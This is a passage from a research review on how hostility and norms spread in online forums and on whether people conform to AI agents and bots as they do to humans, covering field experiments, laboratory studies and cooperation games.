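Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from a randomly chosen group, without notice, and did so for six weeks. It hid anything that about three in ten raters would call toxic, which was 7% of posts, comments and replies. The remaining text was on average 73% less toxic than what the control group saw. The treated group's own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

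This is the strongest causal evidence that hostility spreads between people in their everyday use of social media, but it doesn't show that they learned a norm. Even if users' beliefs about how others behave stay the same, hiding hostile posts leaves them fewer posts to snap back at and keeps them out of comment threads where they might have been rude. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments underneath.

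*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) found that hiding offensive content on Nextdoor, a network where people join under their real names and talk to their neighbours, did not lead people to write less of it. The paper reports two trials of 100,000 users each. The first, in 2022, hid offensive comments only after a member had reported them, and cut views of them by 12%. The second scored posts and comments with Perspective as soon as they appeared, and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither trial changed how much people visited, read or posted.

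The results may differ because the interventions removed different amounts of hostility. Nextdoor users in the first trial saw only two or three reported comments a month, among more than 300 comments, so there was little hostility to remove. The extension hid far milder material and far more of it. Offensive writing was also so rare on Nextdoor that the first trial could have missed a fall of a quarter, like the one on Twitter. Grüning and Katsaros calculated that they could reliably detect effects of 0.02 standard deviations, but the average user wrote about one offensive comment every seven years, and for such a rare event 0.02 standard deviations is roughly half the average. The second trial counted offensive content with a looser threshold and for twice as long, which should have made a change easier to detect.

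In the third experiment, reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) replaced the personalised feeds of two million users of an Indian video app with randomly chosen posts, while six million others kept theirs. She tracked abusive posts about minorities, mainly Muslims. Users with the random feed saw 27% fewer of these posts in a month and shared 20% fewer, but they became 18% more likely to share each one they saw. With the random feed, users whose own feeds had contained the least abuse saw 13 such posts a month instead of ten, but they did not share more. Kalra concluded that people mostly act on fixed tastes. Using a model of their behaviour, she estimated that a 1% cut in exposure reduces sharing by only 0.16%.

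Sharing a video differs from writing a comment, though. Users of the app seldom follow one another and mostly share its videos on other services, such as WhatsApp, so they have few norms to learn on the app itself. Her result is a reason not to assume that exposure changes everyone, but it is weaker evidence about forums where people answer one another by name.

### Posted rules and likes

Rules can teach a norm without insulting anyone, and so without provoking retaliation. J. Nathan Matias, who studies online communities, worked with the volunteer moderators of r/science, a Reddit forum with 13.5 million subscribers, on a 29-day trial in 2016. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) reports that software randomly selected which of 2,190 discussions would have a notice pinned to the top. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way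 to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice listed what moderators would remove, which was jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic remarks and medical advice, and included the sentence "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion." The moderators did not know which discussions had the notice.

Without the notice, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of writing something that moderators let stand. The notice raised that chance by about eight percentage points. It also brought in 70% more comments from newcomers, so the number of removed comments may have risen as well. For every 100 newcomer comments without the notice, moderators would remove about 48. With the notice, there would be 170 comments, and moderators would remove about 66.

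In his 2019 journal article, Matias credits the notice with changing both how people behaved and which people commented. But in his own summary of the trial, he concedes that the software recorded only people who commented, so it could not tell the two effects apart. If the extra newcomers followed the rules 73% of the time, they would account for the whole improvement even if nobody else had changed. Berry and Taylor could largely rule out such a shift in who commented because they knew how people had written before the trial. That check isn't possible for newcomers, who have no earlier comments in the forum.

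The notice may have worked because real moderators were behind it. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people one of seven messages as they entered an imitation social media feed. Some messages described what most people do or approve of, and others appealed to empathy or reputation. None reduced people's engagement with harmful posts, though the messages about what most people do increased engagement with fairly harmless ones. People could ignore a message in an imitation feed without consequences. Grüning and Katsaros cite earlier work on Facebook in which people wrote fewer offensive comments after the platform removed one and told them so, but not after it hid one without telling them. People seem to need some sign of disapproval before they change how they comment.

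People also learn from the approval their posts receive. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, analysed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. They trained a program to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. Outrage is often, but not always, uncivil. When a user's outraged tweets received twice the usual likes and shares, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. Users with long histories on Twitter responded less, perhaps because they had already adjusted.

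Brady and colleagues tried to separate the effect of likes on people's own posts from norm learning, which comes from watching others. On Twitter, people whose contacts had more extreme politics expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict, and likes affected them less. But outraged people may choose such contacts, as the researchers acknowledge. So they ran two experiments, each with 120 people who scrolled through 12 tweets from an imaginary new network. Half saw nine tweets expressing outrage, and the rest saw none. Participants then chose 30 times whether to post an outraged or a neutral tweet, trying to collect as many likes as possible.

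The first choice matters most, because participants made it before receiving any likes. In the first experiment, people who had seen an outraged network favoured the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while those who had seen a calm network favoured the neutral tweet by less than two to one. The second experiment gave nearly the same result. In later rounds, participants also learned from likes, but those in the outraged network learned less from them, presumably because they already knew what their audience wanted.

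These experiments show that people can learn a group's norm from as few as 12 tweets and follow it when they have a reason to. Neither quarrels nor self-selection can explain the result. But the setup was not very realistic. Participants had instructions to work out what the network liked and a reason to please it, and they picked ready-made tweets instead of writing their own. It is less clear whether people casually reading a forum do this unprompted.

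### A few accounts, many comments

People's impression of a thread also depends on whether they count comments or authors. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, surveyed 1,090 Americans in three studies. On average, participants believed that 43% of Reddit users had posted a severely toxic comment, but platform data showed that 3.1% had done so over 18 months. Those accounts wrote a third of all content on the site, toxic or not. In the first study, participants estimated that toxic accounts produced 38% of the content, which was close to the actual share, but they greatly overestimated how many such accounts there were.

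How much the public overestimates the share of toxic accounts depends on the definition of toxic. The 3.1% figure counts only accounts that posted comments nine in ten readers would call severely toxic. If the threshold is half of readers, the share rises to 33%, and the public's guess is not far off. Misunderstanding the strict definition does not explain the gap, because people who were asked to sort 20 sample comments by it did so accurately and still estimated that 45% of accounts were toxic.

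Lee and colleagues found that people who spent more time on Reddit were no more or less accurate about how many users post harmful content, which is odd if their beliefs come from reading Reddit. People overestimate the size of most small groups, and news coverage of online abuse could account for the rest of the error. Even so, a loud few may well set the norm that everyone else perceives, which would explain how a handful of accounts could change how a whole forum's members see it. The researchers did not test whether overestimating harmful users makes people ruder. They did find that telling people the true figure improved their mood, made them think less badly of the nation's morals, and made them more aware that others also want less harmful content. It did not change their general trust in other people.

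Readers misjudge individual comments as well as crowds. Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how much outrage they had felt when they wrote a tweet, and asked observers to judge it from the text (*Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*). The observers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported. A thread can therefore seem angrier than the people in it are, even before anyone responds to the apparent anger.

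### How far people move, and for how long

Some people keep their habits when they move between forums. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports in its literature review that members of Reddit's "manosphere", a group of forums hostile to feminism, keep their distinctive way of writing in unrelated forums. But the forum also affects how people behave. After Reddit banned a large set of forums, the most common reaction among their users, at 38%, was to become both less toxic and less active, according to *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024). Toxic comments had drawn slightly more engagement in the banned forums than elsewhere on Reddit, so users lost an audience that rewarded toxicity. Studies that follow the same people between forums can show how much of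 their behaviour carries over, but people who move, by choice or because of a ban, are not a random sample.

Random assignment deals with selection, but it doesn't show whether people learned a norm or just picked up a mood. To find out, an experimenter would have to put people in a rude or civil thread, measure their mood and what they believe is usual there, and then observe how they write later to other people on another subject. An effect driven by beliefs should be strongest when the new setting seems to have the same members and customs, while one driven by anger should fade within minutes wherever people go. None of the experiments above did all of this.

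Their results give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Cheng's participants in a good mood trolled 35% of the time after a civil opening and 47% after an opening made up entirely of troll posts. That rise of 12 points is about a fifth of the 65-point gap between 35% and the opening's 100%. Those in a bad mood moved 19 of 51 points, or a little over a third. These fractions are probably somewhat too low, because later participants also read one another's comments, which were more mixed. If they replace the halfway rule in the worked example, with bots at full weight, the human rate of incivility rises from 14% to about 18% in a good mood and 22% in a bad one, compared with 26% under the halfway rule.

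There is much less evidence that the effects last. Posting rules and reordering comments affected the thread people were viewing, and the effect of likes appeared in the next day's tweets. Mere exposure to a troll on CNN.com had an effect of half a percentage point in the next discussion. The changes on Facebook and Twitter were measured over six weeks, but the extension hid posts throughout, so the results don't show whether the changes last once people see more hostility again.

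## Experiments that tell people whether the source is human or AI

Cheng's participants had no reason to doubt that people had written the troll posts that made them ruder. The simplest way to test whether bots have the same effect is to show all participants the same behaviour and tell some of them it comes from a machine. Most experiments that do this are short, and few use anything like a forum. But they give researchers more control than a forum does, and some separate informational from normative conformity.

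### Wrong answers from robots

In the classic test of normative conformity, several people in a room say which of a few lines matches another in length. All but one of them are actors who give the same wrong answer. The real participant can easily see the right answer, so going along with the others suggests a wish not to stand out.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, ran this test with humanoid robots in place of the actors. According to Gizmodo, 60 adults took it alone, with three human peers or with three robots, and the humans or robots all gave the same wrong answer in two-thirds of the rounds. Adults often repeated the humans' wrong answers but resisted the robots'. Children aged seven to nine did conform to the robots.

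A robot that argues for its answer can persuade more people than those robots, which only stated theirs, even when people have good reason to disagree. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, 22 secondary school students worked on a geometry problem with a talking robot. All of them produced evidence for the correct solution, but the robot proposed and defended a wrong one. Three students accepted the wrong solution at once, eleven accepted it after a debate, and eight did not accept it. No human played the robot's part for comparison, so a classmate might have persuaded more of them or fewer. The students were also changing their minds about mathematics, where a good argument is a reason to do so. The adults in the line test, whom the robots did not sway, had no such reason.

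### Answers given aloud and answers written down

If people conform to avoid disapproval, they should conform more when others are listening. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* by collecting a public and a private answer to the same question. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without outside influence. The rest first heard somebody else's choices, and in 12 of the dilemmas these went against what people normally choose.

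Some participants joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer, and each participant spoke third from last. Others heard a single synthetic voice that they took for an AI, though a member of the research team was playing recordings. The voice gave either only an answer or an answer with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. After answering aloud, every participant also filled in an individual form.

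With the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% with the AI that did not. Normative conformity should produce this kind of difference between what people tell a group and what they write on a form. One participant who heard the AI asked the interviewer, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

Venerina and colleagues also conclude that the AI that gave reasons changed people's choices about as much as the six humans did, and that the bare AI changed them much less. This result is harder to trust because their index measures how far a participant's answers are from the control group's, and they treat a smaller distance as more conformity, even though nobody had influenced the control group. They also suggest that an AI's reasons may change attitudes for longer than group pressure does, but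 they did not follow up with participants after the session.

The gap between spoken and written answers does not depend on the index, but participants faced six humans in one condition and a single AI in the others, so both the number and kind of sources changed. Six AI voices might have produced a larger gap than one did.

### The same opinion under a different name

Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, avoided that problem by changing only the names attached to a set of opinions. They asked 354 adults in South Korea to make eight judgements on a ten-point scale. Some questions had a measurable answer, such as how many blue shapes a picture contained, while others were matters of interpretation, such as whether a person in a photograph seemed cautious or flexible. After a first judgement, participants saw four opinions that were close to one another, rated how credible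 each was, and could then revise their own. The same opinions carried the names and logos of well-known AI services for 167 people and common Korean names for the other 187.

The researchers scored conformity with a formula in which *M* is the average of the four opinions:

(|first judgement − *M*| − |revised judgement − *M*|) / (|first judgement − *M*| + |revised judgement − *M*|)

A score of 0 means that a person ended up as far from the opinions as before, and a negative score means that they moved away. Someone who starts at 4, sees opinions that average 6.2, and moves to 5 scores 0.29.

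Participants conformed slightly more to the AI services than to sources with human names, a difference of about 0.05 in their scores. They conformed less on questions of interpretation than on measurable ones, but the difference between AI and human sources did not reliably depend on the type of question. When the researchers analyzed each type separately, participants reliably conformed more to AI only when counting shapes, a task where people might well expect a machine to do better.

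Lee, Oh and Jeong also asked participants how often other people ignored them or left them out. Since conforming is one way to win acceptance, the researchers expected exclusion to matter more for conformity to humans than to AI. But exclusion had no relation to conformity to humans, and people who felt more excluded conformed less to AI. Loneliness showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that an AI offers no prospect of acceptance, so isolated people have less reason to go along with it. That explanation would be more convincing if isolated people had conformed more to humans than other participants did. The experimenters did not exclude anyone, so the result may reflect other differences between people who feel left out and those who don't, such as their opinions of AI services.

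Participants answered an online questionnaire on their own devices, with no group to please, so the experiment mostly measured informational conformity, which may be why the machines did so well. Zhong and colleagues' medical task had no audience either, but its first study still found a small preference for humans. When human clinicians agreed with the diagnosis that a symptom suggested, participants stuck to it 84% of the time, compared with 78% when AI clinicians agreed. The gap was widest when the evidence was evenly balanced (69% against 57%) and disappeared when the evidence was strong (89% for both).

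In their second study, Zhong and colleagues showed each adviser's accuracy on a bar chart and set three human advisers against one AI, or three AIs against one human. When the majority was more accurate, the 50 participants followed it 75% of the time, whether it was human or AI. When the majority was less accurate, they followed it 32% of the time if it was human and 31% if it was AI. The label made no detectable difference once people could see how accurate each source was. Few forums show accuracy figures. A newcomer to the high street thread has none for the agents or the regulars, so she is in a position closer to that of a participant in the first study with balanced evidence.

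Disclosure also made no difference in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, an experiment on honesty by Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and colleagues. Participants read advice before a task in which they could earn more money by lying. Advice that encouraged dishonesty made them more dishonest, but advice that encouraged honesty did not make them more honest. This was true of advice from an AI and from humans, whether or not participants were told the source. The asymmetry resembles Bandura's disinhibition. People who are already tempted need only an excuse, and an excuse may work equally well whoever supplies it. But reading advice to lie is different from watching somebody lie, and the experiment did not test whether participants came to think of lying as normal.

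### Generosity and spite

*How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour* (Panizza, Vostroknutov and Coricelli, 2021) came closer to norm learning, because its participants watched another party's conduct towards strangers and then made choices that affected strangers. The experiment, in Trento, Italy, produced usable data from 369 people. Each of them chose about 100 times between a standard split, with 100 points for themselves and 50 for a stranger, and an alternative. The alternative usually gave them fewer points and gave the stranger either more or fewer. Points were worth real money, so participants could give up money to help or hurt the stranger.

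Halfway through, most participants spent 63 rounds predicting what someone else had chosen in the same task, and learned after each one whether they were right. The researchers told each of them that they were predicting the majority choice of a group of earlier participants, the choices of one earlier participant, or those of a computer that followed a fixed criterion. The computer made the same choices as the group. Participants who had leaned towards generosity watched an extremely generous party, and those who had leaned towards spite watched an extremely spiteful one. Then everyone made about 100 more choices. A baseline group made both sets of choices without watching anyone.

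The researchers summarised each person's attitude to the stranger as an angle. At 0° the stranger's points have no value to the person, and at 45° each is worth as much as one's own. A negative angle means the person would give up points to take some from the stranger. Three-quarters of participants leaned towards generosity, with an average of 20°, at which a stranger's point is worth 0.36 of one's own. An increase of 4° raises that to 0.45.

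| Whom participants watched | Number of people | Average shift towards the choices they watched | Shift without the "compliant" participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 132 | −1° | 0° |
| A computer | 74 | 4° | 3° |
| One person | 66 | 6° | 5° |
| A group | 97 | 5° | 5° |

In the third column, the computer appears almost as influential as people, but participants might have changed their behaviour because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. To check, Panizza and colleagues looked at the first round of choices. Someone who often pays to help a stranger and also often pays to hurt one is probably trying to do whatever the experiment seems to call for, so the researchers classed as compliant the 63 people who chose both kinds of alternative at least a quarter of the time.

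When the researchers excluded these people, those who had watched the computer no longer differed reliably from those who had watched nobody, while those who had watched humans still did. The researchers also estimated that somebody with no sign of compliance would shift by 0.2° after watching the computer, 3.7° after watching one person and 4.7° after watching a group. They concluded that the computer's influence came mainly from compliance with the experimenter.

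That is probably right, though the evidence is not strong. The difference between the computer and nobody narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and only 60 people who had watched the computer remained in the comparison. Their shift of 3° was still reliably above zero. The measure of compliance is also indirect.

Even if compliance is the right explanation, it would matter outside the laboratory. A forum's owner could have the same influence as an experimenter, since a newcomer who sees that the owner has installed five agents may reasonably conclude that the owner wants members to write like them. She would then be responding to a human authority whose wishes she inferred from the agents. Labeling the agents as AI could make this inference easier, because she would know that somebody put them there on purpose.

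Participants then rated how socially appropriate various choices were. They could earn €3 if a randomly chosen rating matched the one most others in their session had given, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others believed. The ratings were much the same whether participants had watched humans or the computer. Panizza and colleagues took this as a sign that people had not learned a new norm, and speculated that those who watched humans had learned how closely others follow a norm the participants already held. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) likewise found no reliable difference in what people rated as acceptable when a partner in a repeated group game was labelled as AI.

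However, the design gave participants little chance to learn a new norm. Generous people watched only generous choices, and spiteful people only spiteful ones, so what they saw never contradicted their idea of what was right. A generous person who watched a spiteful group might well have revised that idea.

### When several agents agree

Experiments that pair one person with one machine may underestimate the influence of five agents in a thread. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of the number of agents by telling 93 people that they would talk to one, three or five AI agents. The agents discussed whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads and whether violent video games make young people violent, arguing for the participant's side on one topic and against it on the other. Every participant read the same arguments, either from one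 agent or from several taking turns.

When agents disagreed with participants, those who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one agent moved 0.16 points away from its view. The arguments were the same, so the number of agents must have made the difference. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and more participants rejected the five agents' arguments. Participants who faced several agents also reported more pressure to agree, although they knew that no other human was in the conversation.

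This experiment is the best evidence that labelled agents can produce something like normative pressure, but it is limited. Only one of the two topics showed a reliable difference on its own, and each condition had about 30 people. No group talked to humans, so the agents may have exerted much less pressure than three people would have. The agents also had human-like avatars and manners of speech.

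Agreement among AI agents seems to affect people's beliefs about facts more than their views on values. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, had 127 people discuss one factual claim and one question of values with three AI agents. Some participants faced opposition from all three agents throughout, some from only one, and the rest from one agent at first and eventually all three. On the factual claim, unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest and furthest. On the question of values, opinions moved nearly seven points less on a 100-point scale, and the number of opposing agents mattered less. Some participants decided that agents that kept repeating one another were acting together, and held their own view more firmly.

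In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from panels of AIs. People relied too much on the panel when it agreed, and a single AI that disagreed reduced the pressure to follow the rest. Agreement among people can be good evidence because each person has reached a view separately. Song and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails for AI agents because an operator can easily build them on the same data. The five agents in the high street thread in effect present one opinion about how to argue, which the owner chose to show five times.

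### Five agents discuss a donation

Feng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, asked people directly about norms after a conversation with agents they knew were AI. Participants read about the charity Save the Children and chose how much of their payment to donate, from nothing to $5. They then discussed donating in a group chat with five AI agents and chose an amount again. The researchers gave the agents a similar age, gender, ethnicity and occupation to the participant's for some participants, and a different identity for others.

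The researchers measured the descriptive norm (how common donating was in the group) and the injunctive norm (whether group members thought people should donate). They also asked about pressure to conform.

| Measure | Agents similar to the participant | Agents different from the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive norm rating | 6.21 | 5.31 |
| Injunctive norm rating | 6.50 | 5.35 |
| Peer pressure rating | 4.75 | 3.11 |
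| Average donation before the chat | $0.23 | $0.16 |
| Average donation after the chat | $1.04 | $0.38 |
| Share who raised their donation | 62% | 25% |

The similar agents did better on every measure, as work on reference groups would predict. Participants gave more weight to programs that displayed their own age or ethnicity, which is surprising because they knew the similarity was invented.

But the experiment had only 29 participants, so the 62% was eight people and the 25% was four. If one fewer person had raised their donation after talking to similar agents, the difference in those shares would no longer have been significant. The increase in the average donation was significant with similar agents and marginally significant with different ones. Feng and colleagues call the work a preliminary exploration, and their budget limited its size.

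The experiment had no group that chatted with humans and no group that skipped the chat, so it cannot show whether people would have donated more to please five humans, or whether they gave more because they had thought about the charity for longer. The agents also used arguments from earlier research on persuading people to donate, so some participants may have given more because an argument was good, not because the agents' behaviour made giving seem normal. However, four participants mentioned pressure, and one of them said that if others were doing it, they should too.

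It is also unclear what the norm ratings measure. The published scores come from a comparison between the two versions of the group, so they do not show how much the chat raised anyone's rating. And a person who has just talked to five agents that favour donating will naturally report that donating is common in that group. That report can be accurate even if the person still thinks that most humans give nothing. Feng and colleagues would have had to ask about humans to find out what participants believed about them.

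### A bot that raises missing points

Other researchers have put bots into conversations among people, which is closer to what happens in a forum. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, built a bot called ArgumentBot and tested it in ten-minute text chats where groups of four or five people discussed the use of AI in healthcare. The researchers had collected a list of arguments from 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with the list, and the bot raised a point nobody had mentioned, beginning with "Have you considered".

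There were two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants. In the first, the bot took part under the name "Alex" or "Alex (Moderator)". The second added versions named "Alex (AI Participant)" and "Alex (AI Moderator)". In the first experiment, groups with either version of the bot raised 16.2 distinct arguments on average, against 14.7 without it. The second produced these averages:

| How the bot appeared in the second experiment | Distinct arguments per group |
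|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 |
| AI participant | 16.4 |
| Moderator | 17.4 |
| AI moderator | 16.6 |

The AI label made no reliable difference. With the label, participants voiced slightly fewer arguments when the bot was a moderator and slightly more when it was an ordinary participant, which looks like chance. The bot's rank seems to have mattered more. In the second experiment, individual participants voiced reliably more arguments only if the bot was a moderator, with or without the AI label. Moderators' messages also had an orange highlight, so people may have noticed them more.

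Participants may have guessed that the unlabelled Alex was a bot, since it spoke only three times, at fixed intervals and in a fixed form of words. Those who did would have been in the same position as participants who read the label. Each bot condition in the second experiment also had only about 500 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the label.

The outcome was the number of arguments people voiced, which is not a norm. The bot contributed three points per chat, and groups with the bot produced roughly one or two more arguments than groups without it. People may simply have been answering the bot's points without coming to believe that members ought to consider every side. Participants said they had met more new arguments but did not find the discussion more open to different viewpoints. In the second experiment, most versions of the bot made people feel the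 discussion represented them and others less well. The researchers did not follow anyone into a later chat without the bot, so they could not tell whether people had learned a habit from it.

### Suspecting a bot and moving towards it

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025), 1,265 people knew they might meet a bot but not which account it was. In each of three rounds during the 2024 American election season, they rated how much they believed a political statement that was objectively true or false, then saw three responses and could change their rating. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants. In the treatment group, one came from a bot that always argued for the truth, using news reports and a style that the researchers' software had chosen to suit the reader.

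Ratings moved towards the truth by 0.35 points on a five-point scale in the treatment group and by 0.10 in the control group. (One of the paper's tables swaps these two figures, but its text and other results support this reading.) In a survey afterwards, 51% of the treatment group said that a bot had been involved, compared with 22% of the control group, which had no bot. The treatment group as a whole therefore moved further towards the bot's position than the control group did, even though many of its members noticed something.

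Suspicion may still have made a difference. The 0.35 is an average over people who suspected a bot and people who did not, and those who suspected one may have moved less. People who said afterwards that a bot had been present may also have had the wrong account in mind, since Yan and colleagues found that people in their text chats often picked the wrong one. Unlike the human participants, the bot knew the right answer and had news articles to support it. A human with the same advantages might have moved people as far, or further.

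Proma and colleagues also had participants choose three of six accounts to follow at the end of each round. In the treatment group, 70% followed the bot at least once, and more than half of these followed it in all three rounds. The researchers took this as a sign that people treated the bot as a lasting source of guidance. Some people did keep following it, but the figures don't show much of an overall preference. The published percentages imply that participants followed the bot in between 49% and 60% of rounds, and choosing at random would give 50%.

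The result for human accounts was clearer. The researchers excluded the most accurate account each person followed, which was the bot for anyone who followed it. The remaining people that the treatment group followed still had beliefs closer to the truth than those the control group followed. A bot may therefore influence which people its readers listen to as well as what they believe. That could matter for norms, because choosing whom to follow is one way of choosing a reference group. But participants were choosing sources on questions of fact, and the experiment ended before they could learn norms from the people they followed.

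### The kind of conformity that survives a label

Labelling a source as AI does little to reduce informational conformity, in which people follow others because they think the others are right. People took estimates from AI services at least as readily as from humans, followed accurate AI clinicians as often as accurate human ones, and voiced more arguments with an AI moderator whether or not it was labelled. The label matters more when people conform to gain approval. Adults judging lines repeated wrong answers from humans but not from robots, and people hid their private views from a human group but not from an AI. Song's participants are the main exception, since they felt pressure from several agents they knew were artificial. A group of agents may therefore exert some social pressure, but measuring how much would require an experiment that compares several labelled agents with the same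 number of people.

Most of the outcomes in these experiments are not norms, and few of the researchers claimed that they were.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Did they compare AI with human sources? | Did they ask what is normal or appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venerina and colleagues | Moral choices, spoken and written | Yes | No |
| Lee, Oh and Jeong | Estimates and impressions | Yes | No |
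| Zhong and colleagues | Diagnoses | Yes | No |
| Song and colleagues | Opinions and felt pressure | No | No |
| Vuk and colleagues | Arguments that people voiced | No, only labelled and unlabelled bots | No |
| Proma and colleagues | Belief in factual statements | Only with a group that had no bot | No |
| Panizza and colleagues | Generous and spiteful choices | Yes | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | Donations | No | Yes |

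Only the last two experiments in the table asked about norms. One had too few participants and no human comparison, and the other showed people nothing that would contradict the norm they already held. The rest measured outcomes such as opinions, predictions and donations, which can change without people learning a norm. Someone can change her opinion of self-driving cars without changing her idea of how members of a forum argue about them, and her predictions can become more accurate just because her adviser predicts well. Donations are closer to a measure of norms, because others may approve of giving, but people can give more for many reasons.

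Panizza's results are the only ones here that give a rough value for the weight *w* in the worked example, since they concern conduct towards others and compare a computer with a group. The raw shifts of 4° and 5° imply that people gave the computer about 0.8 of the weight they gave a group. The ratio is 0.6 without the compliant participants, and close to zero for somebody with no sign of compliance. With the example's 14% rate of uncivil comments by humans, these weights lead to a stable human rate of about 25%, 23% and 15% respectively. That range covers the predictions of both the theory that people respond to computers socially and the theory that they follow only their reference group. The computer followed a fixed criterion, made its choices in silence and was the only one of its kind in the room, so an agent that writes fluent replies to the people around it could fall anywhere in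 the range, or outside it.

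## Groups of people and AI agents that interact over many rounds

Forum members interact repeatedly, and every reply changes what the next reader sees. An experiment that shows people a set of opinions once leaves this out. Economists and sociologists study repeated interaction through games that small groups play for money over many rounds, and they have begun to add bots as players. They observe what people do when their choices cost them money, and some also ask players afterwards what they consider normal.

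### One bot among three people

The public goods game sets each player's interest against the group's. Nico Mutzner, Taha Yasseri and Heiko Rauhut used a common version of it in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*. In each round, four players receive 100 tokens apiece and choose how many to put into a shared pot. The software multiplies the pot by 1.5 and splits it equally among the four, whatever each of them put in. A player who gives *c* tokens to a pot that totals *P* ends the round with

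100 − *c* + 1.5*P* / 4

Every token a player gives adds 1.5 tokens to the group's earnings but only 0.375 to her own. If all four players give everything, each ends with 150 tokens, and if nobody gives anything, each keeps 100. But if three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the fourth ends with 212.5 and the others with 112.5. In groups of people, contributions usually fall over the rounds. Players tend to give more when the others have just given more, so the group's contributions in the previous round act as a descriptive norm.

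Mutzner and his colleagues analysed data from 236 people, who played ten rounds in groups of three with a computer program as the fourth player. Some groups read that this player was human and others that it was an AI. The program always gave all 100 tokens, always gave nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round, and the researchers did not tell players which rule it followed. After each round, players saw the group's total and their own earnings, but not what each other player had given.

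Contributions began at 40 to 50 tokens and fell gradually to between 30 and 40 under both labels. The researchers had predicted that people would give less alongside an AI, but they gave only 0.4 tokens less on average, and a formal test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. The researchers had not preregistered that test or its 5-token limit, but the interval around their estimate does not depend on either and is narrow, from 3.75 tokens less to 2.95 more. Leaving out the 44 people who had doubted the description of their group did not change the conclusion.

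The players' beliefs about norms were just as similar, and did not depend reliably on the label. On a four-point scale of social acceptability, giving nothing scored 1.3, giving half scored 3.2, and giving 75 or 100 tokens scored about 3.5. The typical player thought that the others had given 40.8 tokens, close to the actual 41, and that the group expected about 46. The only hint of a difference was that people playing alongside an AI agreed slightly less that they had adjusted their behaviour to the group's expectations, and with so many survey questions that could be chance.

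Between the public goods game and these questions, everyone played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. People who had given more to the pot cooperated more often, and the label again made no reliable difference. The researchers described the partner as someone from the same group, so this round didn't test whether the effects spill over to strangers.

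The bot's conduct had no detectable effect on anyone, whether it was labeled human or AI. The two labels would look equivalent if the bot influenced nobody under either one, so these results don't show that people follow an AI's norms as readily as a human's. Contributions largely overlapped between groups where the bot gave everything and groups where it gave nothing, even though these bots set opposite examples. Groups with the generous bot gave slightly more than the rest, followed by groups with the selfish bot and then groups with the matching bot.

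In this design, the bot's example was likely to have only a small effect on people's giving. The researchers estimated that a person gave about 0.14 tokens more for each extra token the others had given on average in the previous round. Replacing a bot that gives nothing with one that gives everything raises the average of the other three players by 33 tokens, so each person should give fewer than five extra tokens in the next round. With about 40 people for each combination of label and rule, the experiment could easily have missed an effect that small.

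Mutzner and his colleagues acknowledge this limit and regard it as the condition for their result. They add that many online communities are just as opaque. That is true of a like count or a list of trending topics, but in a comment thread each comment shows a name, so readers can tell which account posted a sneering comment.

### Partners whose choices people can see

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) tests whether a bot's conduct affects how people treat the next human they meet, using one-on-one games in which a partner's behavior is hard to miss. In two experiments, 4,171 Americans played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a first partner and then ten rounds with a new one. The first partner was always a bot, though half of the participants believed it was a person. It always cooperated, never cooperated,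 chose at random, or played tit for tat, copying the participant's previous move. The second partner was a real participant, and the researchers told everyone so.

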